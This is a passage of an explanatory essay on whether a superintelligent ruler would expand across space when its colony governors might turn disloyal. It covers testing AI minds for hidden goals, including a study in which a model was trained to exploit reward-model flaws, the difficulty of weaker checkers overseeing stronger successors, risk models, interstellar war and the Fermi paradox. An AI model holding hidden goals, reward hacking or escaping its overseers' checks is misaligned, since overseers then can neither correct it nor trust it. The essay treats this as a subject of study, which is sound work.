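Showing the copy everything is also risky, because whatever changed the governor's goals might change the copy's too. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests using several testers, any of which could trigger a reset of the whole group. It also suggests letting a supervisor monitor only the parts of a mind that would reveal a change of goals, without seeing the argument that caused it. This assumes such parts exist and the supervisor can find them. The paper also warns that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if the minds could suffer, although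 these problems might not deter a ruthless Ruler.

### Looking for a planted goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a small version of this kind of inspection on a present-day model. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, trained the model to have a hidden goal and then asked people to find it.

The researchers first taught the model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One of these flaws was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others they hadn't trained it to exploit, which suggested that it had picked up the general goal of pleasing reward models.

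Four teams investigated the model without being told about its hidden goal, and three of them found it. Those three could study the model's internal computation and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. The Ruler would have the same access as the successful teams. But the training data contained useful clues, because it included documents describing the flaws. A goal that arose by accident, or after a million years in a colony, might leave no such clues.

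Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI auditors. A single investigation found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 per cent. AI systems can therefore help check other AI systems, but even with pooled findings, these auditors missed a deliberately planted goal more often than they found it.

### Checking a mind stronger than the checker

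Much of the case for testing depends on the testers being at least as clever as the system they test. The Ruler could meet this condition by sending out an exact copy of itself or something simpler. But if a governor later built a more capable successor, the successor might notice flaws in the tests that the governor had missed, or do harm that the governor didn't recognise.

*AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution could avoid this problem by never improving its AI. This would be safest for a colony whose design was already close to the best possible.

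A colony that did want to improve could do so in small steps. The paper suggests making each new system only slightly stronger than the individual testers, and giving many testers extra computing power to check each of its decisions, in the hope that together they would be more capable than the new system. Nobody knows whether this would keep working over many steps, since a thousand weak chess players voting on every move don't necessarily beat a grandmaster.

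Small steps also mean more checks. If each successor were 10 per cent more capable than the last, a hundred steps would multiply capability by nearly 14,000 (assuming a single number can measure it). If each check had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a disloyal successor, the chance of passing at least one in a hundred checks would be about 10 per cent, and that successor would then help to check the next one. The colony could bring back a copy of its original governor for every check, but by the hundredth step that copy would be judging a mind thousands of times more capable than itself, and would be no better placed than a human trying to check the Ruler.

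## How much damage one disloyal colony could do

No check is perfect, so a Ruler that founds enough colonies should expect some to turn disloyal. If each disloyal colony could damage only its own star system, the Ruler could accept the losses. But if a single disloyal colony could destroy all the others and the Ruler's home, every new colony would put everything else at risk.

### The best number of colonies

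A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much depends on the damage one disloyal colony could do. The Ruler values its home at *V* and each of its *N* colonies at *v*. Each colony turns disloyal with probability *p*, independently of the others.

If a failure costs the Ruler only the colony that failed, the expected value of home and colonies together is

*V* + *Nv*(1 − *p*).

If a disloyal colony is worth nothing to the Ruler, each extra colony adds *v*(1 − *p*) on average. This is always positive, so the Ruler should found as many colonies as it can, even if half of them will turn disloyal. A disloyal colony might instead do things the Ruler hates. But if *p* is one in a million, a disloyal colony would have to do about a million times as much harm as a loyal one does good before the Ruler should stop founding them.

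Now suppose that one failure destroys everything. The Ruler keeps what it has only if all *N* colonies stay loyal. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small, so the expected value is about

e^(−*pN*) (*V* + *Nv*).

This peaks at

*N* = 1/*p* − *V*/*v*.

An extra colony adds value *v* but brings a chance *p* of losing everything the Ruler already has, *V* + *Nv*. It is worth founding only if *v* is larger than *p*(*V* + *Nv*), which grows with every colony.

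Suppose *p* is one in a million. The Ruler should found about a million colonies if the home is worth the same as one colony, but none if the home is worth a million colonies. In the second case, the first colony would add a millionth of *V* and bring a one-in-a-million chance of losing *V*, so the Ruler would gain nothing.

The table shows what happens on either side of the peak when the home is worth as much as one colony. Staying at home has a value of 1.

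| Colonies | Chance that none fails | Expected value, in colonies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 9,900 |
| 1 million | 37% | 368,000 |
| 10 million | 0.0045% | 454 |
| 20 million | 0.0000002% | 0.04 |

At the peak, the Ruler has a 63 per cent chance of losing everything. A Ruler that wanted a 99 per cent chance of keeping everything would stop at about 10,000 colonies.

The damage might also have a limited range. If a disloyal colony could destroy its whole galaxy but nothing outside it, the formula would apply to each galaxy separately. The Ruler would settle only about a million stars in each galaxy, but it could settle any number of galaxies. The model limits the total number of settled stars only if damage can spread as far as the colonies do.

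### Why time tightens the limit

So far *p* has covered a colony's whole future. If a colony instead has a small chance *r* of failing each year, the limit over *T* years becomes 1/(*rT*) − *V*/*v*. Suppose *r* is one in a trillion and the home is again worth one colony. The Ruler could have about a million colonies if they had to last a million years, 999 for a billion years, and nine for 100 billion years.

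A civilisation with more colonies accumulates risk faster. Jordan Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, quotes Toby Ord's point that a civilisation with 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century.

A Ruler might also care about what its colonies produce along the way, such as theorems, and not just what is left at the end. If each colony had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing each year, the colonies would average a trillion colony-years before the first failure. That could mean a thousand colonies for a billion years or a million colonies for a million years. Founding more colonies would give the Ruler its theorems sooner, but hardly any more theorems in total.

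Stone argued earlier, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), that even a tiny risk per star system makes a galaxy-wide catastrophe almost certain eventually. This holds if the risk stays roughly constant, but the risk might fall as colonies learn more. If the yearly risk started at one in a trillion and halved every million years, each colony's total future risk would be about 1.4 in a million. The Ruler could then keep nearly 700,000 colonies forever.

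### One design or many

Colonies built to the same design would not fail independently. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that eventually makes every colony using it disloyal. The Ruler can use one design everywhere or divide its colonies equally among several.

| Designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Share of colonies that each flaw affects |
|---|---|---|
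| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% |

If failures stay local, the Ruler expects to lose 1 per cent of its colonies however many designs it uses. Using many designs is then safer, because the Ruler is very unlikely to lose most of its colonies at once. But if one failure destroys everything, the Ruler's chance of surviving falls from 99 per cent with one design to 37 per cent with a hundred. Forethought sees the same drawback in varying the design of guards, since a single flawed design could let one star system destroy the others.

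Using a single design also removes the limit on the number of colonies. If either all of them are flawed or none are, the thousandth adds no risk beyond that of the first. A Ruler willing to accept a 1 per cent risk for one colony could found a billion at the same risk. Stone likewise observes that if every star system ran the same program, the chance of a galaxy-wide catastrophe would be very close to either 0 or 1. But governors that start out identical will learn different things, so some independent risk will return.

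The Ruler might do better to mix designs within each colony. It could install the same three designs in every colony and require two of them to agree before anyone did anything dangerous. If the flaws were independent, the chance that at least two of the three were flawed would be about 0.03 per cent, roughly a thirtieth of the risk with a single design. This would work only if none of the three could overpower the other two. The same designer might also well make the same mistake in all three.

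### War between stars

A disloyal colony that wanted to conquer the others would have to win a war. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has explained an analysis of such wars by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In this scenario, two civilisations control galaxies 2.5 million light years apart and have every technology that known physics allows, and a well-prepared defender has a large advantage.

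The attacker could combine the output of its stars into lasers that would destroy the Earth in microseconds, and the defender would get no warning. But the attacker would see its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could still hit stars and planets, because their movements are predictable. The defender could avoid most of the damage by living in billions of habitats that changed course at random.

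Missiles travelling near the speed of light could steer towards a moving target. But at 90 per cent of light speed, the defender could have about 250,000 years' warning and would only have to push them off course. Launching one kilogram at that speed takes more than 10¹⁷ joules. Pushing that kilogram sideways at 100 metres per second takes at least about 10,000 joules, and if it is still a light-day away, it will miss by nearly 10,000 kilometres. A real laser would need far more energy than this minimum, and the missile could try to steer back, but the enormous gap between the two energies leaves the defender a wide margin.

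An invasion fleet would have to brake, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. The fleet would then face defenders with all their industry nearby, while its own supplies were millions of light years away.

The Ruler's colonies could be much closer together than this. Between stars five light years apart, the same missile would give less than seven months' warning. Lasers would benefit even more from the shorter distance, because the target would have less time to move away from its expected position. Suppose a habitat can change its velocity by one kilometre per second in an unpredictable direction. After five million years it could be anywhere within about 17 light years of its expected position, but after ten years it must be within about twice the Earth–Sun distance. The area an attacker has to cover is 250 billion times smaller.

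If a disloyal colony could focus the whole output of a star like the Sun into a narrow beam, it could sweep the smaller area in a year. Each point would receive nearly as much energy in a single flash as sunlight brings to the Earth in a year. The same colony would need 250 billion years to sweep the larger area from Andromeda.

Wiblin also makes an exception for young civilisations that cluster around predictable targets. A new colony would fit this description. It might be just a probe and a small factory beside a star, while a disloyal neighbour might already have a star's energy. The neighbour would also know how the Ruler designs its defences. However, the disloyal colony would start out alone against many, and the others could change their defences after they arrived.

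A disloyal colony could therefore be very dangerous to its neighbours but not much of a threat to other galaxies. Stone seems to have moved towards this view. In 2025 he expected attackers to win at the limits of technology, because destructive power has always outpaced defence (nuclear weapons could destroy any country within an hour). By 2026 he thought fundamental physics probably favoured the defender. This would also have a drawback for the Ruler, because a well-defended disloyal colony would be almost impossible to recapture.

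### Harm without conquest

According to Forethought, even if strong defences made conquest impossible, a single rogue star system could still harm everyone else by seizing unclaimed resources in a wasteful race, creating astronomical suffering, or destroying the universe.

The damage to the Ruler would depend on when the race started. If one of the first ten colonies turned disloyal, its descendants might take most of the galaxy. If it turned disloyal after loyal colonies had settled and fortified every star, there would be nothing left for it to take. The Ruler therefore has most reason to worry about its earliest colonies, which it will also have the least experience to guide it in founding.

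Suffering in a disloyal colony would matter only to a Ruler that cared about it. Such a Ruler might be unable to stop the suffering, because the defences that protect loyal colonies would protect the disloyal one too. But the suffering would not destroy other colonies, so it belongs in the version of the model where failures stay local.

A disloyal colony could also do damage by sending messages. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that a misaligned AI or a harmful ideology could spread as information at the speed of light. It quotes Ord's view that unaligned AI, like vacuum collapse, would probably affect every planet if it affected one, but replies that someone at the other end has to receive the AI. It expects some worlds to cut off communication, perhaps with the help of their own superintelligences. If there were enough settlements, the future would still be large even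 if only a minority survived.

A colony that stopped listening to its neighbours to protect itself might also miss orders from the Ruler. The colony could instead accept only short messages in a fixed format and never run programs from outside, but then the Ruler could not transmit copies of itself there in an emergency. Stone suggests keeping populations apart to stop a dangerous idea from spreading, but adds that each might discover the idea independently.

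### Ways to destroy everything

Stone's 2025 post lists dangers that might destroy a civilisation of any size. The table shows most of them, with his guesses about whether each is possible and whether it would end a galactic civilisation if somebody started it.

| Danger | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Engineering |
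| Hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Engineering |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | Speculative physics |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | Speculative physics |
| Runaway decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | Very speculative physics |
| Changes to the constants of nature | 10% | 100% | Very speculative physics |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% | Very speculative physics |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | Very speculative physics |

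The two engineering dangers, hostile replicating spacecraft and strange matter, are kinds of war, and a civilisation that was watching for them might win. In his 2026 post, Stone says that the spacecraft might be easy to stop unless they first had time to multiply in uninhabited space. Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone thinks an advanced civilisation could probably contain it, perhaps by repelling it with gravitational waves.

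Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a danger with no defence. Physicists describe space as full of fields, and the fields' present state, called the vacuum, may be only "metastable". This means it is stable unless disturbed, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside, but a lower-energy state exists. If something pushed a small region of space into that lower state, the region would expand at almost the speed of light, so nobody would have a useful warning. The effective laws of physics inside the region would be different, and nothing like present-day matter would survive.

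The Standard Model, the leading theory of particle physics, implies such a hollow, but only if physicists extend it to energies far above anything they have tested. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 105 experts on this question, 20 of whom replied. Their average estimate of the chance that the vacuum is metastable was 45.6 per cent. Seven put it at 10 per cent or less, seven put it at 70 per cent or more, and the other six chose 50 per cent, often to say that nobody could know.

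The survey then asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 answered 0 per cent, and five answered between 90 and 100. The paper gives the average as 18.8 per cent, although the answers it describes would average at least 25 per cent. An average is misleading anyway, because almost nobody gave an answer near it.

Some who answered zero argued that the early universe was extremely hot and dense, and that natural events since then have probably already included every experiment a civilisation could perform. Others thought the necessary energy was out of reach. Those who answered 90 per cent or more argued that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow, and suggested artificial black holes or particle accelerators as wide as the Sun.

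That last argument goes too far. Physics allows a black hole heavier than all the matter in the observable universe, but nobody could collect enough matter to make one. The argument from nature is better, but it also has a gap, because engineers can arrange matter in ways that never occur naturally. The survey was also small. Stone and colleagues suspect that some respondents gave low figures because they feared encouraging scare stories about present-day experiments, which the team does not consider dangerous.

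### Who would do it, and how far it would reach

Even if a disloyal colony could destroy everything, it would seldom want to. For example, a governor that had come to prefer cast metal to bent metal would lose all its metal if it triggered vacuum decay. The *p* in the model should therefore be the chance that a colony turns disloyal and destroys everything, not just that it turns disloyal. If one colony in a million turned disloyal and one in a thousand of those destroyed everything, the limit would rise from about a million colonies to a billion.

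Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering across a galaxy. Any colony, even a loyal one, might also cause the disaster by accident. He suggests that if the trigger needed a great deal of energy, a rule could keep every colony's resources below that amount. If it took the output of a hundred stars, for example, each colony could be limited to one. But colonies could pool their resources, and a disloyal colony would ignore the rule unless something stronger enforced it.

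The expansion of the universe could also limit the damage by carrying distant colonies permanently out of reach. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* mentions this, but also argues that some colonies would be permanently safe because probes would fly apart at nearly twice the speed of light. That speed would not protect them in a static universe, because a bubble growing at light speed eventually catches anything slower.

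A bubble or a missile can travel no farther than a message, so colonies too distant to send a message to the Ruler's home are also too distant to destroy it. Most colonies would be that distant if the ships were fast. The Ruler could found them without adding any risk to its home, although each could still destroy other colonies across billions of light years. Colonies in nearby galaxies would stay dangerous until the expansion of the universe cut them off.

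### Choosing before the physics is settled

The best reason to expect damage to stay fairly local is that every weapon based on known physics becomes weaker, slower or less accurate over long distances. The strongest counterargument is that one real universal danger would be enough to cause wider damage. Stone assumes that his list contains less than half of these dangers, since a list made today may leave out most of what a superintelligence could discover. In 2026 he put the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

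The Ruler can include this uncertainty in the model. Let *q* be the chance that one failure could destroy everything. The expected value is then about

(1 − *q*)(*V* + *Nv*(1 − *p*)) + *q* e^(−*pN*) (*V* + *Nv*).

Suppose *q* is 10 per cent, *p* is still one in a million, and the home is worth a million colonies. This Ruler had no reason to found even one colony when the danger was certain, but founding ten million would now give it an expected value of about 9.9*V*. If the danger is real, the Ruler would almost certainly lose everything. But there is a 90 per cent chance that the danger isn't real, and the Ruler would then have eleven times what it started with.

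A Ruler that only wanted the highest expected value would accept that bet. One that would not risk its home on a 10 per cent chance of ruin could wait and study the physics first. Stone expects that progress in particle physics will eventually show whether vacuum decay is possible. Waiting helps less with dangers that nobody has thought of, because the Ruler would never know whether it had found them all.

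## What staying at home would cost, and what the absence of visible aliens shows

A Ruler that never leaves home gives up almost everything it could have reached. Even if it only waits for better physics, or for a better way to keep its governors loyal, the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of its reach every year, and rivals may be claiming others.

### The galaxies within reach

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate how many galaxies probes could reach if they set out now. A probe's practical speed depends mainly on how it brakes at its destination, because it has to carry the fuel for braking. The table gives their results for three types of braking rocket. The last two columns show how long the launches would take if they used all the energy from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Building the swarm would involve taking Mercury apart over about 31 years.

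| Speed | Braking rocket | Farthest galaxy, in billions of light years | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The 500-ton replicator comes from a cautious 1980 design, and Armstrong and Sandberg treat it as an upper limit. Even the most energy-intensive launch in the table would use only about two-millionths of the Sun's remaining energy output.

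These probes coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. Ships that stopped along the way and sped up again could get about twice as far at half of light speed.

Ord includes fainter galaxies and everything that light could reach, and counts about 20 billion galaxies. Their stars give off roughly 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, compared with 4 × 10²⁶ for the Sun. A Ruler that stayed in the solar system would therefore have one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight it might have had. If it settled only the Local Group, it would have 55 of the 20 billion galaxies.

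### The price of waiting

About three galaxies become unreachable each year, which Ord points out is only about one part in five billion of the reachable volume. Delaying expansion by a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent.

The Ruler can weigh this loss against the risk of disloyalty. Suppose 10 per cent of its colonies would turn disloyal if it left now, and research could halve that share. The loyal share would then rise from 90 to 95 per cent, so the Ruler would gain overall even if the research took 250 million years. If the research only reduced the disloyal share from 10 to 9.9 per cent, the Ruler would still gain by waiting five million years.

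The Ruler could also use the time to build faster ships. The number of reachable galaxies grows with the cube of the speed, so ships that were 0.1 per cent faster would reach about 0.3 per cent more galaxies. That would make up for a delay of about 15 million years.

Stars would keep burning while the Ruler waited, but they turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. If the Ruler could collect energy that way, the missed starlight would be a small loss by comparison.

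While it waits, the Ruler could lose much more to danger at home than to galaxies receding out of reach. If the solar system had a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster the Ruler couldn't survive, the Ruler would have a 63 per cent chance of losing everything during a million-year wait. Its own goals would also have to stay the same throughout.

For a patient Ruler in a safe home, then, doubts about its governors are a good reason to delay leaving but a much weaker reason never to leave. If research never made the governors any safer, those doubts could still keep the Ruler at home forever. But waiting would then gain it nothing, and it would have to decide whether to accept the risk as it stood.

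### How much is enough

Whether the Ruler should accept that risk depends on how much it wants the extra resources. As before, suppose that the Ruler would lose everything, including its home, if expansion failed. It should then expand only if the chance of failure is below the share of the total value that expansion would add. The table applies this rule to three possible goals.

| How the Ruler values resources | Value of home alone | Value of everything reachable | Highest risk worth taking |
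|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much is twice as good | 1 | 10²⁰ | Almost 100% |
| Each tenfold increase in power adds one point, counting from one watt | 26.6 | 46.6 | 43% |
| Home already provides 99.9% of what it wants | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1% |

A Ruler that wanted as much bent metal as possible would have the first goal. It should risk its home on any plan with a better than one in 10²⁰ chance of working, unless waiting would improve the odds. A Ruler might find this conclusion so reckless that it rejects maximising expected value. A Ruler with the last goal might want to look after the people of one planet, which it could do almost perfectly from home.

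Some goals that seem to need endless resources may also need only one region. Suppose the Ruler wants the answer to a single enormous calculation. It could do far more computing with the same fuel if it waited for the universe to cool. But distant galaxies would lose contact with home in about 150 billion years, so they would have to finish their work and send back the results while space was still relatively warm. Ord estimates that a billion galaxies working to that deadline might achieve only about as much as a single galaxy that waited 500 billion years. He warns that hardware may not work at such low temperatures, and other researchers have questioned the gain from waiting. A Ruler that wanted many separate theorems, and didn't need to collect them in one place, would still benefit from every galaxy.

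A Ruler that put its own survival first might found a colony or stay at home, depending on the risks. A colony might save it from a nearby supernova, but might also rebel. Suppose the home system has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed by accident, and the colony has a 0.5 per cent chance of turning disloyal and destroying the home. Founding the colony then raises the Ruler's chance of surviving somewhere from 99 to about 99.5 per cent. If the two risks were swapped, it should stay at home. This comparison assumes that the Ruler would count a surviving copy as its own survival.

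### Meeting somebody who didn't stay

The Ruler's security also depends on what others are doing. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilisations that would all be happy to leave the universe empty but can't be sure the others will. Each knows that another may take distant galaxies as a precaution, which would look like aggression to outsiders. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the safest course for each is to get there first, since doing so takes so few resources.

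A Ruler with one star would be in a poor position if it met a rival with thousands of galaxies. Long distances favour the defender, but the rival could settle the neighbouring stars and attack from there.

Hanson predicted on Overcoming Bias that governments might give such a meeting little weight, since it could be a billion years away. The same reasoning would apply to an impatient Ruler. If a Ruler's concern for future events halved with every million years of delay, it would discount a danger a billion years away by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If its concern halved only every billion years, it would care half as much about that danger as about one today.

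A Ruler with rivals also loses more by waiting. Suppose that rivals on every side would reach the Ruler's home in a billion years, and that all ships are equally fast. If the Ruler set out now, it would meet them halfway. A delay of a million years would shrink the radius of its territory by 0.1 per cent and the volume by 0.3 per cent (leaving out the expansion of the universe). That loss is still small, though it is fifteen times the loss without rivals. A delay of 100 million years would shrink the volume by 27 per cent. A Ruler that expected such rivals could therefore spend a few million years studying how to control its governors, but probably not hundreds of millions.

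### Could restraint explain the empty sky?

Older civilisations would have had plenty of time to spread across the galaxy, yet we see no sign of any. People call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion* suggests that the control problem might explain it. Advanced civilisations would tend to build superintelligent Rulers, which would stop anyone from leaving. This restraint would then be what Hanson calls a Great Filter, a barrier that keeps almost all life from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space.

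Like Sagan and Newman's argument about prudent civilisations, this explanation works only if almost every Ruler stays at home. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that ships travelling at half of light speed could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99 per cent of light speed, ships that set out five billion years ago could have reached us from 388 million galaxies.

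Suppose that each of the 2.6 million galaxies had produced just one civilisation able to expand, and that each civilisation decided independently whether to do so. For an even chance that none of them reached us, each could have at most about a one in 3.7 million chance of choosing to expand. With 388 million galaxies, the limit would be about one in 560 million. If only ten such civilisations had ever existed, the limit would be about one in fifteen, but then the rarity of civilisations would explain the absence of visible aliens much more than their restraint would.

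In a review of *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Moore (2022) objects to all explanations of this type. He argues that aliens should be at least as varied as life on Earth, so he sees no reason why they would all have the same motives.

This objection applies only partly to the control problem. Every Ruler, whatever its nature, would face the same distances and the same difficulty in trusting its subordinates, and it could stop its own subjects from leaving. But Rulers with different goals would accept different risks. For restraint to explain why we see no aliens, Rulers that always wanted more would have to be extremely rare, or expansion would have to be almost certain to fail.

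A Ruler that stays at home also can't stop other civilisations from expanding. A single early civilisation could restrain all the others with police probes like Armstrong and Sandberg's, even if they didn't all think alike, but it would have to expand first.

### Aliens too fast to see coming

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), whose paper Moore reviewed, argue that expanding civilisations could be common even though we see none. Such a civilisation, which they call "grabby", spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents others from arising there and lasts until another one displaces it.

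Their argument starts from how early we seem to have appeared. They assume that life has to get through *n* "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *T* is then proportional to

*T*ⁿ.

If producing a civilisation takes six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce one. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so if their planets are suitable, most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain why we are so early by arguing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that finds it empty must appear before then.

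Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. If all the steps happen to be completed in time, they should be spaced about equally, however difficult each was, and the time left at the end should be about as long as the interval between steps. Complex life has roughly 5.4 billion years to develop on Earth, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 gives about five intervals, and so four steps. The 0.4 billion years that passed before life appeared would suggest more than twelve. They use six as a cautious middle value for their model. They also treat our own date as typical for a civilisation that might become grabby, and infer from the absence of visible aliens that grabby civilisations expand quickly.

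The faster a civilisation expands, the less time observers have to see it before its ships arrive. Suppose one starts expanding a billion light years away. Its first light reaches us after a billion years, and its ships arrive a billion years after that if they travel at half light speed. At 90 per cent of light speed, they arrive only 111 million years after the light. Most observers who could see such a fast civilisation would therefore meet it soon, and few of those it hadn't yet reached would be able to see it.

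On these assumptions, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and it might be 200 million to two billion years before we meet one. The absence of visible aliens would then be weak evidence that civilisations limit their expansion, because ships could be on their way to us from half the universe.

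The estimate depends on humanity having appeared unusually early. If planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, the date of our arrival is much less surprising and may not need a deadline to explain it. Hanson and colleagues reply that such explanations assume life must follow a path much like Earth's.

They also estimate that, if quiet civilisations last a million years, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 turn grabby. For us to expect one to be active there now, the fraction would have to be below about one in ten million. Very strong restraint would make the fraction that low, but so would anything else that stopped quiet civilisations from spreading, such as early extinction.

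The grabby model also does not specify whether anyone controls the expansion. In a discussion recorded in the Foresight Institute's *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, Hanson said that a "civilisation" in the model is just something that starts in one place and spreads. He thought the spread would most likely happen without central coordination. Expansion by loyal colonies would therefore look the same in his model as expansion by colonies that had escaped control.

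### Expansion that nobody notices

Grabby civilisations are visible by definition, but other civilisations might have reasons to expand without being seen. In *Silent cosmic rulers*, Magnus Vinding (2024) imagines aliens who spread widely, leave most of what they find untouched and let new life develop. Such aliens could already be here, and would step in only to stop a young civilisation from becoming a rival.

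One motive he suggests is control. A civilisation that kept its presence in each star system small might reduce the danger of its colonies drifting apart or fighting. A Ruler might find this attractive, since a small outpost with little industry would be less dangerous if it rebelled. The need for control would then limit what the Ruler built in each system, but not how far it expanded.

Other suggested motives are to study young civilisations or to hide from enemies. Vinding argues that people dismiss his picture too quickly, but he doesn't claim it is the most likely one. His picture would also allow for many more observers like us than the grabby model does. That might count in its favour, though philosophers disagree about how to use this type of evidence.

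A civilisation might give up little by hiding. Ord describes one that puts off visible projects in each galaxy until their light can no longer leave the region the civilisation will eventually settle. Outsiders would then see nothing until it reached them. A patient civilisation would lose only some starlight by waiting. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise think that taking the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

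It is hard to explain why anyone would stay hidden for so long. *Hidden universal expansion* describes civilisations that would settle the universe and then sleep until it gets colder. They should still want machines to gather gas and stop stars from drifting out of their galaxies, and astronomers might notice that work. A single colony that broke the silence could also reveal the others. Hidden expansion therefore requires either very loyal colonies or guards strong enough to stop any that might reveal themselves.

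### What astronomers have looked for

A civilisation that captures starlight has to release the energy as heat. Collectors at about the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun would glow in the infrared, so a galaxy full of them would be dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

In 2015, a team led by Roger Griffith reported a search of about 100,000 galaxies observed by NASA's WISE infrared telescope. None seemed to be turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty gave off enough infrared light that the figure could be above 50 per cent, but dust warmed by young stars can produce the same glow.

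Erik Zackrisson and colleagues used a different method in the same year. A disk galaxy's brightness can be estimated from its rotation speed, and collectors would dim the galaxy without changing its rotation. Among 1,359 disk galaxies they found no strong candidate, and they tentatively concluded that at most 0.3 per cent of such galaxies have been engineered in this way.

If the 100,000 galaxies were independent cases, finding none above 85 per cent would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about three in 100,000 exceed that level. But they are not independent, because the galaxies settled by one civilisation would be neighbours. On Hanson's estimates, a single civilisation could take over as many galaxies as the survey covered, so the survey is closer to a test of a few possible territories than of 100,000.

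These surveys would also miss a Ruler that stayed at home, because one star wrapped in collectors makes no noticeable difference to a galaxy. Astronomers have to look for it star by star within the Milky Way. In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues searched data on about five million stars and found seven candidates, all small red stars with extra infrared light. Another team soon found radio sources close to three of the seven, which suggests that dusty galaxies in the background produce the infrared excess.

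In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Sergey Ivliev accepts that civilisations using whole galaxies are rare or absent but argues that machines might still be expanding quietly. He would put more effort into looking for faint signs and for objects left in our own solar system. He cites an earlier proposal to search images of the Moon for alien artefacts.

### Silence fits too many explanations

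*Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) discusses three explanations for why we see no aliens: intelligent life is rare, expansion is difficult, or aliens are present but hidden. We would expect to see no aliens under any of the three, so we can't tell which is right from the fact that we see none.

Suppose that before looking at the sky, someone gave a 60 per cent chance to rarity, 20 to restraint, 10 to hidden expansion and 10 to expansion that we would certainly have seen. Seeing no aliens rules out the last possibility and raises the others to about 67, 22 and 11 per cent. Restraint becomes slightly more likely, but rarity is still three times as likely as restraint.

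Even restraint may have nothing to do with control. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that civilisations can't keep up exponential growth, so the ones that last may be those that grow slowly. Kowald argued that probes might wear out. According to *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026), several civilisations could exist in our galaxy without noticing one another if each lasted between about 5,000 and 100,000 years.

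A discovery could tell us more than the absence of visible aliens does. If astronomers found a star that had been surrounded by solar collectors for a billion years, with untouched stars all around it, they would have good evidence that the collectors' owner could have expanded and didn't. They would still have to find out whether it stayed because it distrusted its subordinates or because it had all it wanted.
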